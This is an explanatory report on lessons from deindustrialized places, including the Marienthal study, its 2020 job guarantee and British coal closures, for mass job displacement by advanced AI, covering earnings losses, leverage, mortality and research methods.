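# Lessons from deindustrialized regions for mass job displacement by advanced AI

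## Job displacement, leverage and how researchers measure them

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the work has gone, such as when a plant closes, a company lays off much of its staff, or imports or machines take over the task. It does not include being fired for one's conduct. Deindustrialization is a lasting fall in a region's manufacturing or mining employment. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) reports that the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6 percent in 1991 to 8.4 percent in 2007. Britain, which industrialized first, has deindustrialized further. It now has one of the lowest levels of industrial activity in the developed world, according to the Economics Observatory, a website where British economists write for the public.

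Workers also lose jobs all the time in healthy economies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. By that definition, 7.4 million Americans were displaced between 2023 and 2025, including 3.3 million who had held their job for at least three years. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of this longer-tenured group were working again, 18.3 percent were unemployed, and 15.7 percent had left the labor force and so were no longer counted in the unemployment rate. Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, only about half earned as much as before. The rest earned less, and wage insurance is a payment that replaces part of such a loss.

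Artificial intelligence has led economists to revisit earlier episodes of mass job loss. They usually compare it to the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports after 2001 that cost the United States some 2.4 million jobs, according to MIT Sloan's *What is China shock?*. Most economists had expected laid-off workers to find new employers or move to new towns, but in many factory towns they did neither. EIG's *AI versus the China Shock* questions the parallel, but traces the present worry partly to that mistake, which nobody wants to repeat with office workers. The labor economist David Autor, quoted by MIT, adds that American firms experienced Chinese competition as a pure loss, whereas AI offers them higher productivity, which makes it attractive to employers and potentially more disruptive for workers. Economists who once dismissed such fears have begun to take them seriously, according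 to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), though many still saw little evidence of mass displacement when Fortune (2026) surveyed the debate in May.

### Leverage and its channels

People who lose their jobs lose income and may also lose leverage. People have leverage when they can make an employer or a government respond because they can withhold something it needs. They can withhold their work, taxes, votes and obedience. Bargaining power is workers' leverage over employers, and it shows up in wages, contracts, union strength and strikes.

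Workers' most obvious source of leverage is their labor. A strike stops production, and when a skilled worker quits, the employer loses years of training. Both threats depend on the employer wanting the work done, so miners who strike at a pit the company has already decided to close have little leverage.

Taxes give people leverage more slowly. Hardly anyone can refuse to pay them, but a government that depends on taxes on wages and spending has a reason to keep people earning. Displacement shrinks that tax base. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) lists falling house prices and tax revenues among earlier findings about the American areas most exposed to Chinese competition. At the extreme, a rentier state gets its income mainly from a resource such as oil and can do without taxing its people's work at all.

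People who lose their jobs can still vote, but job loss may affect whether they do and whether any party thinks it needs their support. If their other forms of leverage fail, they can still refuse to obey. Blockades, riots and noncompliance make governing harder even when the people involved have no employer and pay no tax, but how much this matters depends on how much force the government is willing to use.

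Political scientists disagree about whether these channels are independent of one another. The dispute goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving, or taking one's money or labor elsewhere) and voice (complaining, voting, protesting). According to *Taking Voice Seriously*, the most prominent attempts to model Hirschman's ideas make exit the ultimate source of influence, so citizens who cannot leave have no power, however loudly they complain. The essay rejects that conclusion and defends voice as the more direct way citizens influence states. If the exit models are right, a government can safely ignore the votes and protests of people whose work nobody needs, but if voice has force of its own, displaced workers lose only one of their channels of influence.

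### Mortality, participation and bargaining power

Researchers have tracked dozens of outcomes after closures and layoffs, from house prices to marriage. Three of them bear most directly on what people lost and how much leverage they still had.

Mortality is the hardest measure to dispute, because a death certificate records a date and a cause. Unemployment can fall because people stop looking for work, and survey answers can change with the public mood. Much of the American research concerns deaths of despair, the name that the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton gave to deaths from suicide, drug poisoning and alcohol-related disease. Losing work might kill in other ways, so the death rate from all causes matters as well. Studies have to compare people of the same age, because a declining town's death rate rises when young adults leave, even if no one dies sooner.

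Political participation mainly means turnout, the share of eligible people who vote. Surveys also measure political efficacy, a person's belief that they can understand politics and that officials will respond to them. Both are distinct from vote choice, which is what the Economics Observatory describes when it reports that the British localities hit hardest by austerity in the 2010s were mostly former industrial centers and were more likely to vote to leave the European Union. A town that stops voting has almost certainly lost leverage, but an angry swing from one party to another may increase it by giving politicians a reason to court the town.

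Bargaining power is the hardest of the three to measure. Union density, the share of employees who belong to a trade union, is easy to count, but a union can keep its members while becoming less willing to confront employers. A year without strikes may mean that workers were too weak to strike or that the threat of a strike was enough to win what they wanted. Wages are a useful indicator, especially the premium that some employers pay above what the same person could earn elsewhere. For whole countries, economists use the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, though it changes for many reasons besides union strength.

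The outcomes can also affect each other. British dockworkers lost their jobs en masse when shipping containers arrived in the 1960s, but research described by the Economics Observatory found no long-run effect on their employment, sick leave or mortality. The Observatory says this is "perhaps" because their unions had negotiated long-lasting guarantees. The caution is fair, since dockers differed from miners and steelworkers in other ways. Still, the dockers' bargaining power before the shock may have helped them stay healthy after it.

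### Comparing places by exposure

When a town declines, it is hard to tell what caused any of these outcomes, because factories close during recessions, drugs arrive and young people move away, all at the same time. Economists have two main ways of isolating the effect of lost work.

One is to compare places according to their exposure: how strongly each stood to be hit, calculated from its industries before the shock arrived. For each industry, take its share of local jobs and multiply by the size of the shock to that industry nationally. Then add up:

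*exposure of a place = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × shock to that industry)*

In a hypothetical example, furniture factories provide 30 percent of the jobs in Milltown and 5 percent in Harborton. Furniture imports then rise by $10,000 for every furniture worker in the country, while imports in other industries don't change. Milltown's exposure is 0.30 × $10,000, or $3,000 per worker, and Harborton's is 0.05 × $10,000, or $500. These are averages over all workers in each town, including nurses and bus drivers.

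Adding up the industries matters when a place has more than one. Suppose Harborton also has 10 percent of its jobs in toy factories, and toy imports rise by $25,000 per toy worker. That adds $2,500 to Harborton's exposure, which is now also $3,000, even though half as many of its people work in factories. Autor and colleagues used this kind of measure for Chinese imports and found that exposure in real places depended mostly on which goods the factories made. The size of a place's manufacturing sector explained less than a quarter of the variation.

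The study covered all 722 commuting zones on the US mainland, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. In the median zone, exposure grew by $890 per worker during the 1990s and at a rate of $2,110 per worker per decade between 2000 and 2007. A zone at the 75th percentile had roughly twice the exposure of one at the 25th.

The researcher then checks whether outcomes got worse where exposure was higher. In the simple version, with furniture only, suppose factory jobs as a share of the population fall by 4 percentage points in Milltown and 1.5 points in Harborton. Milltown has $2,500 more exposure and a drop that is 2.5 points larger, or one point per $1,000. The same arithmetic works for death rates or turnout, and for other shocks. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) traces the method's technical name, "shift-share", to a descriptive technique from around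 1960, and lists later versions built on technology shocks and immigration. For AI, researchers have replaced industries with tasks. EIG, for example, uses a measure of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could help people finish in half the time or less.

A correlation of this kind may not be causal. Furniture imports might rise because Americans are buying more furniture, and the factories could be doing fine. Autor and colleagues therefore predicted each industry's import growth from Chinese sales of the same goods to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, and used the local job mix from ten years earlier. They argued that the import growth shared by the United States and those countries came mostly from China's own rise. They conceded that they could not categorically rule out that new technology was weakening labor-intensive industries in every rich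 country and imports were filling the gap.

*A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) gives two possible grounds for trusting such a comparison. The first is that the shocks are as good as random across many industries. Differences between furniture towns and other towns then do not matter, because the average of many random draws is itself random. The second is that local job shares are unrelated to where each town was heading, so Milltown and Harborton would have followed parallel paths without the shock. For Chinese imports, the three economists prefer the first argument. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2018) points out that an unobserved trend such as automation would invalidate the second if it hit the same industries. It also warns that the same chance events tend to affect places with similar industries,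 so the usual formulas can overstate how certain a result is.

The argument that shocks hit industries as if by lottery works only when a study covers many industries. A study of coalfields has one industry and one shock, so it has to assume that mining areas and their comparison areas would have followed parallel paths if the pits had stayed open. To support that assumption, it should show that the two groups were moving together before the pits closed.

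Even a perfect exposure study measures only differences between places, not a national total. Milltown's loss of 4 points and Harborton's loss of 1.5 give the same estimate as if Milltown had lost 2.5 and Harborton had not changed, or if Milltown had lost 1 and Harborton had gained 1.5. Anything that moved both towns equally, such as cheaper goods or lower interest rates, drops out of the comparison. Autor and colleagues wrote in their 2021 paper that their method shows whether manufacturing jobs fell by more in exposed places, but cannot by itself show whether trade reduced them nationally. Estimating the national effect takes an economic model and its assumptions. A town's average also doesn't show who in the town was hurt, and deaths in Milltown may rise among people who never worked in a furniture factory.

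### Following displaced workers

The other design follows individuals. Researchers find people who lost their jobs in a mass layoff and similar people who kept theirs, then track both groups for years before and after the layoff.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, used Pennsylvania's administrative records, which gave quarterly earnings for 5 percent of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986. They studied workers who had been with the same firm for at least six years by the start of 1980. Since the records didn't show why workers left, they kept only those who left firms whose employment had dropped at least 30 percent below its late-1970s peak. Some may have quit or been fired, but most had probably lost their jobs because there was less work.

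Here are the average yearly earnings of the group who lost their jobs at the end of 1981, in 1987 dollars:

| | Displaced workers | Workers who kept their jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

The displaced workers already earned less than other workers in the 1970s, so the later gap of $8,008 overstates their loss. Their own pay fell by about $2,100, which understates the loss because they also missed the raises other workers got. Jacobson and colleagues took the widening of the gap, about $5,200 a year, as the cost of displacement. Earnings had also begun to fall before the layoff, as overtime shrank and firms sent people home for weeks at a time, so a study that measures losses only from the last day of work misses some of them. Across all their displaced workers, annual losses five years after the layoff were about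 25 percent of earlier earnings.

That number excludes roughly a quarter of the displaced workers, who never again had earnings in the state's records. The economists dropped them because they could not tell the unemployed from people who had moved away. Including them would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points. But the comparison group includes only people who kept the same job through 1986, which raises the estimate, because some of the displaced workers would surely have lost their jobs a few years later anyway.

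Part of what displaced workers lose is bargaining power. In Pennsylvania, workers from heavily unionized durable-goods manufacturers had especially large losses, which makes sense if their old wages included a premium that their next employer had no reason to pay. More recently, *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing and Structural Change* (Helm, Kügler and Schönberg, 2025) found that people who lost manufacturing jobs had considerably larger wage losses than people who lost service jobs, and larger drops in the premium that their employer paid. The losses from manufacturing have grown over time, most of all for low-paid workers.

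This design misses people who are harmed by a plant closure but didn't work at the plant. Suppliers lose orders and nearby diners lose customers, but their workers are never counted as displaced. Some may even end up in the comparison group, where their losses make the harm to displaced workers look smaller. These effects can be large. Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg's *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* compared German regions hit by a mass layoff with similar regions that escaped one, and found that the affected regions went on to lose many more jobs than the layoff itself had removed. The people already working in those regions fared considerably better than the job counts suggest. Presumably much of the damage was hiring that never happened, and a study that starts from a list of employees cannot count the school-leavers who would have been hired.

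This design also measures leverage poorly, for a similar reason. When a union loses half its members, the remaining members lose bargaining power even though they kept their jobs. The design also needs a comparison group of workers who stayed employed. If a whole village depended on one factory, the nearest such workers live elsewhere, so comparing the two groups mixes the effect of losing a job with the effects of the factory's closure on the rest of the village.

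## Marienthal: a factory village that lost its work

Marienthal is a settlement about twenty miles southeast of Vienna that grew up around a textile mill founded in 1830. Its workers used strikes as leverage. They struck for higher wages in 1890, until soldiers put the strike down, and after the First World War their workers' council led repeated stoppages. In 1925 the entire workforce joined a national textile strike. In July 1929 the company began closing the mill one department at a time, and the last looms stopped in February 1930. Sixty men stayed on to dismantle part of the plant. One member of the workers' council turned the job down because he did not want to help destroy the place where he had worked.

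At the end of 1931, researchers from a small institute attached to the University of Vienna arrived to study the village. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the results in 1933 in a book known in English as *Marienthal*, which became a classic of social research. Of the village's 478 households, 367 had nobody in work. Nearly all of these lived on unemployment relief, and their incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages. Relief lasted 20 to 30 weeks. A local commission could then grant a smaller emergency payment, which also ran out. Anyone caught earning money could lose their relief, and one man lost his for playing the mouth organ for money.

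### How the team studied the village

The researchers decided that nobody on the team should only observe. They handed out secondhand clothes, brought in doctors for free consultations and taught dressmaking, while taking notes throughout. They kept a file on every family, wrote down 62 life histories, and asked 80 people to list what they had done in each hour of a day. About forty families recorded their meals for a week.

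The researchers also collected existing records, such as library loans, newspaper subscriptions and club membership. These helped them check people's own accounts, which conflicted. Lazarsfeld's 1932 report on the study mentions contradictory stories about the food that children took to school. A teacher counted the packed lunches. On the day before relief was due, 19 of 38 children had dry bread or nothing, and on the day after, only two did.

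The best-known measurement came near the end of the fieldwork, after someone noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women. The team hid behind a window and counted how often people stopped. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of 32 women. The team then timed 50 people who walked without stopping. More than half the men went at only two miles an hour, and most of the women walked faster.

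### More free time, less public life

Loans from the Marienthal library fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, although the unemployed had more time to read and the library had abolished its borrowing fee and recently acquired the books of a neighboring village's library. Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60 percent between 1927 and 1930, even though unemployed readers could get it for four groschen a copy. A lighter paper with the same politics cost ten groschen and lost only 27 percent of its subscriptions, so people seem to have been losing interest in politics as well as saving money.

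Between 1927 and 1931 the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its local members and the German nationalist athletic club lost about half, although both had cut their fees for the unemployed to almost nothing. The glee club lost 62 percent, partly because many of its singers were office staff who left when the factory closed. The groups that held steady or grew tended to offer a financial benefit. The cycling club helped with compulsory insurance, and the cremation society, which spared families the cost of a funeral, grew by 19 percent. Among the young, political activity was associated with having a job. Only 7 of the 37 Young Socialist Workers were unemployed.

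Party meetings in Marienthal used to end in fist fights. In the 1932 provincial election, which was heated elsewhere in Austria, the worst incident was that a few posters were destroyed. Some of the hostility had turned on neighbors instead. In 1928–29 villagers sent the relief commission 9 reports accusing someone of working while drawing relief. In 1930–31 they sent 28, and 21 of those were unfounded. The team also saw many acts of kindness, and local officials thought the balance between public spirit and selfishness had not changed.

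Turnout stayed between 92 and 94 percent, and the Social Democrats kept about four-fifths of the vote. But voting was compulsory in Austria, so high turnout can't show whether people still cared to vote. Later research on places with voluntary voting is a better guide.

The time sheets were so empty that the team could not analyze them hour by hour as planned. One man's entry for the end of his morning was "in the meantime midday comes around". Women's days were full because they still had households to run, and Jahoda and colleagues called them unpaid rather than unemployed. Many of them wanted to go back to the mill, even though they used to work eight hours there before starting on the housework. One said she wanted to return "not only for the money" and that a person stuck between four walls "isn't really alive".

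### Four attitudes

The researchers sorted 100 families into four groups. Unbroken families still made plans and looked for work. Resigned families kept an orderly home and had calm, even happy moments, but expected nothing from the future. Families in despair also kept their homes in order, but were depressed and had stopped trying. Apathetic families neglected their homes and children.

| Attitude | Families out of 100 | Average monthly income per consumer unit |
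|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 16 | 34 schillings |
| Resigned | 48 | 30 schillings |
| In despair | 11 | 25 schillings |
| Apathetic | 25 | 19 schillings |

A "consumer unit" is one adult man, and women and children count as fractions. A difference of five schillings a month, roughly the gap between one group and the next, could mean that a family cooked with sugar rather than saccharine.

The table covers only the hundred neediest families, so it makes the village look worse than it was. The team believed that these hundred included every family in despair or apathy, 36 in all, or about 7 percent of the village. It assumed that the village's other families were resigned or unbroken in the same three-to-one ratio as in the table, so its figures of 70 percent resigned and 23 percent unbroken are informed guesses.

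The researchers suspected that families slid from one group to the next as their clothes wore out and their relief ran down. But the village had recovered somewhat from the first shock. The theater club staged four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930, and the wrestling club disbanded and then re-formed.

### Apathy or revolt?

Marienthal stayed calm, although many people at the time expected mass unemployment to end in revolt. The sociologist Christian Fleck, who wrote the introduction to a later edition of the book, says that Marxists of all kinds were waiting for the revolution that would follow capitalism's final breakdown. If joblessness were enough to cause an uprising, Marienthal was a likely place for one, because its people were organized, mostly socialist and used to striking, and they had all lost their work at about the same time. Its calm counts against the idea that joblessness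 alone leads to revolt.

The Marienthal study doesn't show that joblessness usually leads to apathy. Jahoda and colleagues pointed out that political conflict was growing in Germany, and they did not rule out a revolt in Marienthal if conditions got worse. Lazarsfeld later suggested that the early Nazi movement had succeeded partly by taking unemployed men into barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary training. If he was right, people who drift away from a library or a party branch may still join a movement that gives them something to do all day.

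Other research from the Depression also points toward apathy. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) cites a 1938 review of more than 100 studies, which generally found apathy rather than radicalization. Lazarsfeld was one of the review's two authors, so it is not a fully independent check.

The study also has weaknesses even as an account of Marienthal. The team had no similar village with a working factory for comparison, so some of the fall in membership might have happened anyway. Sixty people had left since 1930, most of them under forty and probably among the most energetic. Lazarsfeld admitted decades later that the team had never explained how it chose its samples and had built its categories by intuition. Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, argues that readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins. The researchers had close ties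 to the Social Democrats, and Otto Bauer, a leading party thinker, had suggested the village to them, although a socialist would hardly have hoped to find apathy there.

The hardest problem in interpreting Marienthal is that the villagers lost their work, most of their income and their leverage all at once. They could no longer strike, and the commission that paid their relief did not need anything from them. Jahoda and colleagues wrote that the villagers' collective influence over their situation was "very slight and indirect". Giving up on politics may therefore have been a realistic judgment as much as a psychological injury. That would not explain why people stopped borrowing novels, which suggests there was another cause as well.

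Jahoda spent much of her later career studying what work gives people besides pay. By 1982 she had identified five things: a structure for their time, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, a recognized place in society, and regular activity. The women of Marienthal fit this theory fairly well. Housework gave their days a structure, and the team saw no sign that they had lost their sense of time as the men had. But they said they missed the company they had had at the mill, which housework did not replace.

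When Jahoda returned to the village in late 1933, Austria's new authoritarian government was pushing the unemployed into a work service. She opposed the regime but defended the scheme because she thought only work of some kind could counter the villagers' resignation.

### The job guarantee of 2020

Almost ninety years later, the public employment service of Lower Austria tested that idea in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. From October 2020 to March 2024 it guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participants first had to complete up to about eight weeks of training. They could then refuse a job without losing benefits, but nobody who was offered one did. Some went to private employers, and the service paid all of their wage costs for three months and 66 percent for another nine. Most of the jobs were at a new social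 enterprise that did gardening, carpentry, childcare and other local work. Everyone earned at least the minimum set by collective bargaining, around €1,500 a month in 2020.

The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner helped design the test. They paired the first 62 participants, matching them as closely as possible on age, sex, education, health, benefits and past unemployment, then randomly assigned one member of each pair to the first wave and the other to the second. The first wave started jobs in December 2020 and the second in April 2021. A survey in February 2021 could therefore compare people who had been offered work with people who were just beginning their training.

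Average monthly income was €1,280 in the first wave and €888 in the second, whose members were still living on benefits. The table gives some of the other results, scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. The last column is the probability of a gap at least that large in the first wave's favor if the program had no effect.

| Outcome | First wave | Second wave | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
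| Economic security | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.4% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 2.9% |
| Well-being | 0.73 | 0.58 | 3.3% |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 5.7% |
| Social inclusion | 0.76 | 0.52 | 8.3% |
| Physical health | 0.83 | 0.76 | 11.9% |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17.3% |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.4% |

Kasy and Lehner emphasize a large gain, from 0.57 to 0.68, on an index of the benefits of work that Jahoda described. But the index averages six parts, and one of them, freedom from financial strain, accounts for nearly a third of the gain. Time structure, the benefit most closely associated with Marienthal, improved the least of the six. Neither its improvement nor the one in social inclusion is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Only about 20 people in each wave answered these questions, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

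Anxiety, depression and self-rated health also did not clearly change, and neither did patience, trust or willingness to take risks. The economists had not expected physical health or these preferences to shift within months, and they took the lack of change as a sign that participants weren't just giving flattering answers.

People in the second wave knew that jobs were coming, which may have improved their well-being early and hidden part of the program's effect. Kasy and Lehner therefore also surveyed 71 long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. Even before their jobs began, people in the second wave had higher well-being, status and social inclusion than those surveyed in the other towns. In 2022, when both waves had been offered work, most of the program's benefits had lasted. The comparison with the other towns is weaker than the randomized one because only about a third of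 the people approached there responded.

To measure the effect on the whole municipality, the economists compared it with a weighted average of towns whose unemployment had followed the same path for ten years. They fixed the weights before the program began. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points relative to this average, more than in any of the 25 towns they used as a check. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point, but roughly three in ten of those towns did as well or better without a program. The economists found no sign that the guaranteed jobs had pushed other residents out of work.

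The experiment can't separate the effect of working from the effect of having €392 more a month. That would require a third group that received the money without a job. The experiment's main outcomes also don't include voting, party membership or protest, so it doesn't show whether a guaranteed job would have brought the people of 1932 back into politics.

The program had a budget of €7.4 million, or about €66,000 over three and a half years for each of the 112 people who were eligible at some point. That figure does not subtract the benefits they would have received anyway. Kasy and Lehner estimate that the employment service's spending rose by 28 percent for a time and that participants' incomes rose by an amount equal to the extra spending. Net costs were lower after the first 18 months, as more people moved into unsubsidized jobs.

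## The British coalfields after the pits closed

British coal miners lost their work and their leverage over decades, during which they defeated the national government three times, whereas the mill workers of Marienthal lost theirs in less than a year. *The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) puts the number of miners at 1.1 million in 1913 and 237,000 in 1980. The industry employed 695,000 people at 1,400 mines when the state took it over in 1947, according to *Fighting for the soul of coal* (2024), a history of pit closures under public ownership. When the government sold the industry in 1994, only 18 deep mines and around 9,000 workers remained. Kellingley in Yorkshire, the last large deep mine, closed in December 2015.

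### How the miners won, and then lost

Most of the pits closed before Margaret Thatcher became prime minister in 1979. At one point in the 1960s the state-owned National Coal Board was shutting an average of three every two weeks. The National Union of Mineworkers did not call a national strike, because its leaders had long campaigned for public ownership and wanted to protect it. The board also offered miners transfers to other coalfields, but Bob Fall, the thousandth Durham miner to move to the East Midlands, started work at a colliery that closed six months later.

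The threat of a strike still limited the pace of closures. When a Conservative minister asked for more in 1963, the board's chairman, Lord Robens, refused. He said the existing program was the largest the board could negotiate peacefully with the unions.

In 1972 and 1974 the miners held their first national strikes since 1926. Both were over pay, but *Fighting for the soul of coal* argues that they also drew on years of anger about closures, even in politically moderate coalfields. Coal still generated most of Britain's electricity, and both strikes came in winter. In 1972 pickets blocked deliveries to power stations, homes lost power, and the government conceded a large pay rise within weeks. By 1974 the price of oil had risen so sharply that it was not a practical substitute for coal. The government put much of industry on a three-day week to save electricity. The prime minister, Edward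 Heath, called an election over the dispute and lost. The next government settled with the miners and promised new investment in coal.

The miners won again in February 1981. The board announced 50 closures, miners in South Wales walked out, and those in Durham, Kent and Scotland joined them. Thatcher's government withdrew the plan.

In March 1984 the miners struck against a new round of closures, and this time they lost after nearly a year. The government had built up large stocks of coal at power stations, which also burned far more oil than usual during the strike, and the strike began just as winter demand was ending. Most Nottinghamshire miners kept working, partly because the union's leaders had called the strike without a national ballot, and a huge police operation kept their pits open. The government had studied the union's divisions during the 1981 dispute. In 1983 it put Ian MacGregor,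 who had cut thousands of jobs at British Steel, in charge of the Coal Board.

Earlier closures had helped divide the union. Most were in Scotland, Wales and the north of England, while the board invested in Yorkshire and the Midlands, so Nottinghamshire miners had less reason to fear for their jobs. Abe Moffat, the Scottish miners' leader, had warned in 1959 that closing pits only in Scotland and South Wales would break the union's unity. Twenty years later, only 28 percent of miners voted to strike to save a pit in Nottinghamshire itself.

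Coal's share of the energy Britain used also fell, from 73 percent in 1960 to 30 percent in 1990. But it cannot have changed much between 1981, when the government gave way to the miners, and 1984, when it did not. In those three years the government prepared for a long strike, which seems to have mattered more than any change in the value of the miners' work.

The miners' demand was also harder to win by striking, because a strike at a pit due to close costs the employer little. They needed miners at profitable pits to strike too, and many of those pits were in Nottinghamshire.

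After the strike, miners had little say in pit closures. In March 1985 the board's deputy chairman told managers to impose future closures without consultation, and a third of Britain's mines closed in 1985 and 1986. Nottinghamshire miners who had worked during the strike formed their own union, but their pits closed too over the following years. Falling demand for coal doesn't fully explain the speed of the cuts. Under public ownership, Britain shed a larger share of its miners than France did, even though Britain remained more dependent on coal. Germany and Spain later closed mines under agreements that compensated the workers.

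### What miners and their children lost

*Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,152 people who left mining for good between 1979 and 1995. All were between 25 and 55 and had worked for the same employer for at least two years. The data came from a survey of one percent of employees, which employers must by law fill in from payroll records. The economists matched each miner with a factory worker of similar age, location, occupation and past earnings, then compared the two groups over the next fifteen years.

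| Miners included | Earnings loss after one year | Earnings loss after 15 years | Total loss, in years of former pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with a job at the time | 40% | 20% | 3.9 |
| Those who found work within four years | 80% | 10–20% | 4.0 |
| Everyone | 90% | 30% | 6.0 |

In the last two rows, a miner with no recorded earnings is treated as earning nothing. The totals discount later losses by 5 percent a year, and the largest is about £100,000 in 2000 prices. For comparison, Rud and colleagues cite an American study of mass layoffs that estimated losses over two decades at 1.7 years of former pay.

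The 90 percent figure is probably too high. The survey leaves out the self-employed, so a miner who became a taxi driver could appear to be earning nothing. The researchers also counted everyone who left mining, including any who would have left anyway. However, their choice of comparison group may have made the losses look smaller, because British factories were cutting jobs too. When they compared miners only with metalworkers, whose industry was in similar trouble, the estimated losses were if anything larger.

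Miners who found new jobs worked about as many hours as before, so their lower earnings came from lower hourly pay. Part of the lost pay may have been for skills that other employers didn't need. Miners' wages may also have included a premium won by their union, as in the unionized factories of Pennsylvania, and compensation for danger. Rud and colleagues could not separate these explanations. If much of the lost pay was compensation for danger, the fall in earnings overstates how much worse off the miners were, since their new jobs were safer.

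Many miners never worked again. The economists cite earlier research that found that about 30 percent of the people who were miners in 1981 had a job in 1991. About half said they were permanently sick or had retired early. Few had moved away to look for work.

Across the coalfields, official unemployment did not rise nearly as much as the number of jobs fell. Large numbers of men moved onto incapacity benefits, which the state pays to people whose health keeps them from working. Many had real health problems, but some would have been working if there had been plenty of jobs nearby. Fothergill and colleagues describe how claims then spread to people who had never been miners. Former miners competed for the remaining jobs, and the people who lost out, including women, tended to be the least healthy. By 2023 nearly all the former miners had reached pension age, yet 11.3 percent of working-age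 adults in the coalfields were claiming incapacity benefits, compared with 8.1 percent across Britain and 5.8 percent in South East England.

The researchers estimate this "hidden unemployment" by comparing each area's incapacity claims with those in the most prosperous parts of the country, after allowing for differences in underlying health. With it included, unemployment in the coalfields was 7.3 percent of working-age adults in 2022. The official rate for 2023, which leaves out anyone not looking for work, was 3.7 percent, slightly below the national average. Incapacity benefits gave people an income, but they also kept much of the damage out of the official rate, the statistic that voters and politicians watch most closely.

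Children were affected too. Brey and Rueda (2024), in *The Death of King Coal and the Scars of Deindustrialization*, used two long-running studies of people born in 1958 and 1970. Those who lived through pit closures as children grew up poorer, had worse health throughout their lives and accumulated less wealth. Their own children were also less healthy. Before the closures, the affected children had been no different from the others, which makes it more likely that the closures caused the later differences. Moving away helped only partly, and few people did it.

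People born in 1958 turned sixteen in 1974, so any closures they experienced as children came before Thatcher took office. In those years the National Coal Board still consulted the union and offered miners transfers. If closures harmed these children as much as those born in 1970, consultation and transfers were not enough to protect families.

### Mortality after dangerous work ends

When a pit closes, miners lose their income, but they also stop breathing coal dust. Closure can therefore shorten some lives and lengthen others. Studies of mortality in the coalfields reach different conclusions depending on which deaths they count and which places they compare.

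Williams and Saville (2026), in *Close a pit, kill a community*, studied deaths of despair (from drugs, alcohol and suicide) between 2015 and 2023 in 7,264 small areas covering all of England and Wales. They compared areas that had never had a pit with those whose last pit closed before 1946, between 1946 and 1979, or from 1980 onward. Adjusted for age and sex, death rates from all three causes were higher in the former mining areas.

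Saville, writing for a general audience, reports that deaths in the former coalfields were higher than in areas with no mining history, by 27 to 52 percent for alcohol, 23 to 53 percent for drugs and 7 to 19 percent for suicide. Bangor University's *New study links higher mortality rates from suicide, alcohol and drugs* applies the 53 percent figure to all three causes, but that figure is the top of the range for drugs alone.

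Former mining areas are also poorer, and poor areas tend to have more of these deaths. Adjusting for deprivation narrowed the gaps but did not eliminate them. Alcohol and drug deaths remained higher in former mining areas generally, while suicide remained higher only where the last pit had closed since 1980.

It isn't clear which set of figures better measures the effect of closure. Much of the deprivation in these areas resulted from losing the pits, so adjusting for it leaves out some of the harm that the closures did. But the unadjusted figures may include the effects of poverty that had other causes. Healthier people may also have been more likely to move away, leaving a sicker population behind.

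The higher death rates in places whose last pit closed before 1946 are especially hard to interpret, because hardly anyone who died there between 2015 and 2023 can have worked in the local pit. The loss of an industry may affect a place for generations, or mining areas may always have differed from others, for example in how much people drank. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need death rates from before the pits closed, but this study's data start in 2015.

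*Health in coal mining areas*, from BlueSky Education, summarizes a more encouraging study by Matthew Shaikh. To separate the effects of dangerous work from those of unemployment and poverty, Shaikh compared deaths from all causes in mining districts in England and Wales with those in socially and economically similar districts that had no mines. In 1981 the male death rate was about 123 per 100,000 higher in the mining districts than in the matched districts, and the female rate was about 67 higher. By 2019 the gap had shrunk by 91 percent for men and 70 percent for women, to about 11 and 20 extra deaths per 100,000.

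The gap closed fastest in the 1990s, just after most of the remaining pits had shut. Former miners no longer faced the hazards of the job, and young men no longer started work underground. Lung disease from coal dust can take decades to kill, which may be why the gap took so long to close.

Dangerous work can't directly explain the gap among women, though, because women did not work underground. Pollution may have contributed, or the matched districts may have been better off in ways Shaikh's data did not capture. Either could also explain some of the gap among men.

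These results are compatible with those of Williams and Saville. Suicide, drugs and alcohol cause only a few percent of all deaths, so deaths from these causes can remain unusually common in the coalfields while overall death rates improve. Shaikh also compared mining districts with other struggling places, not with the country as a whole. Fothergill and colleagues found that people in the coalfields still die about a year younger, on average, than people nationally, and that this gap barely changed between the late 2000s and the mid-2010s. The coalfields seem to have become about as healthy as other poor areas.

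American data make it easier to separate the effects of the job from those of the hazard. In *A Not-So-Just Transition?*, Thombs, Sovacool and colleagues (2026) compared life expectancy in 3,076 counties from 2012 to 2019 with three measures of coal mining: the number of jobs, hours worked per miner and coal output. They expected job losses, longer hours and more pollution each to shorten lives, but did not expect extra mining jobs to affect life expectancy.

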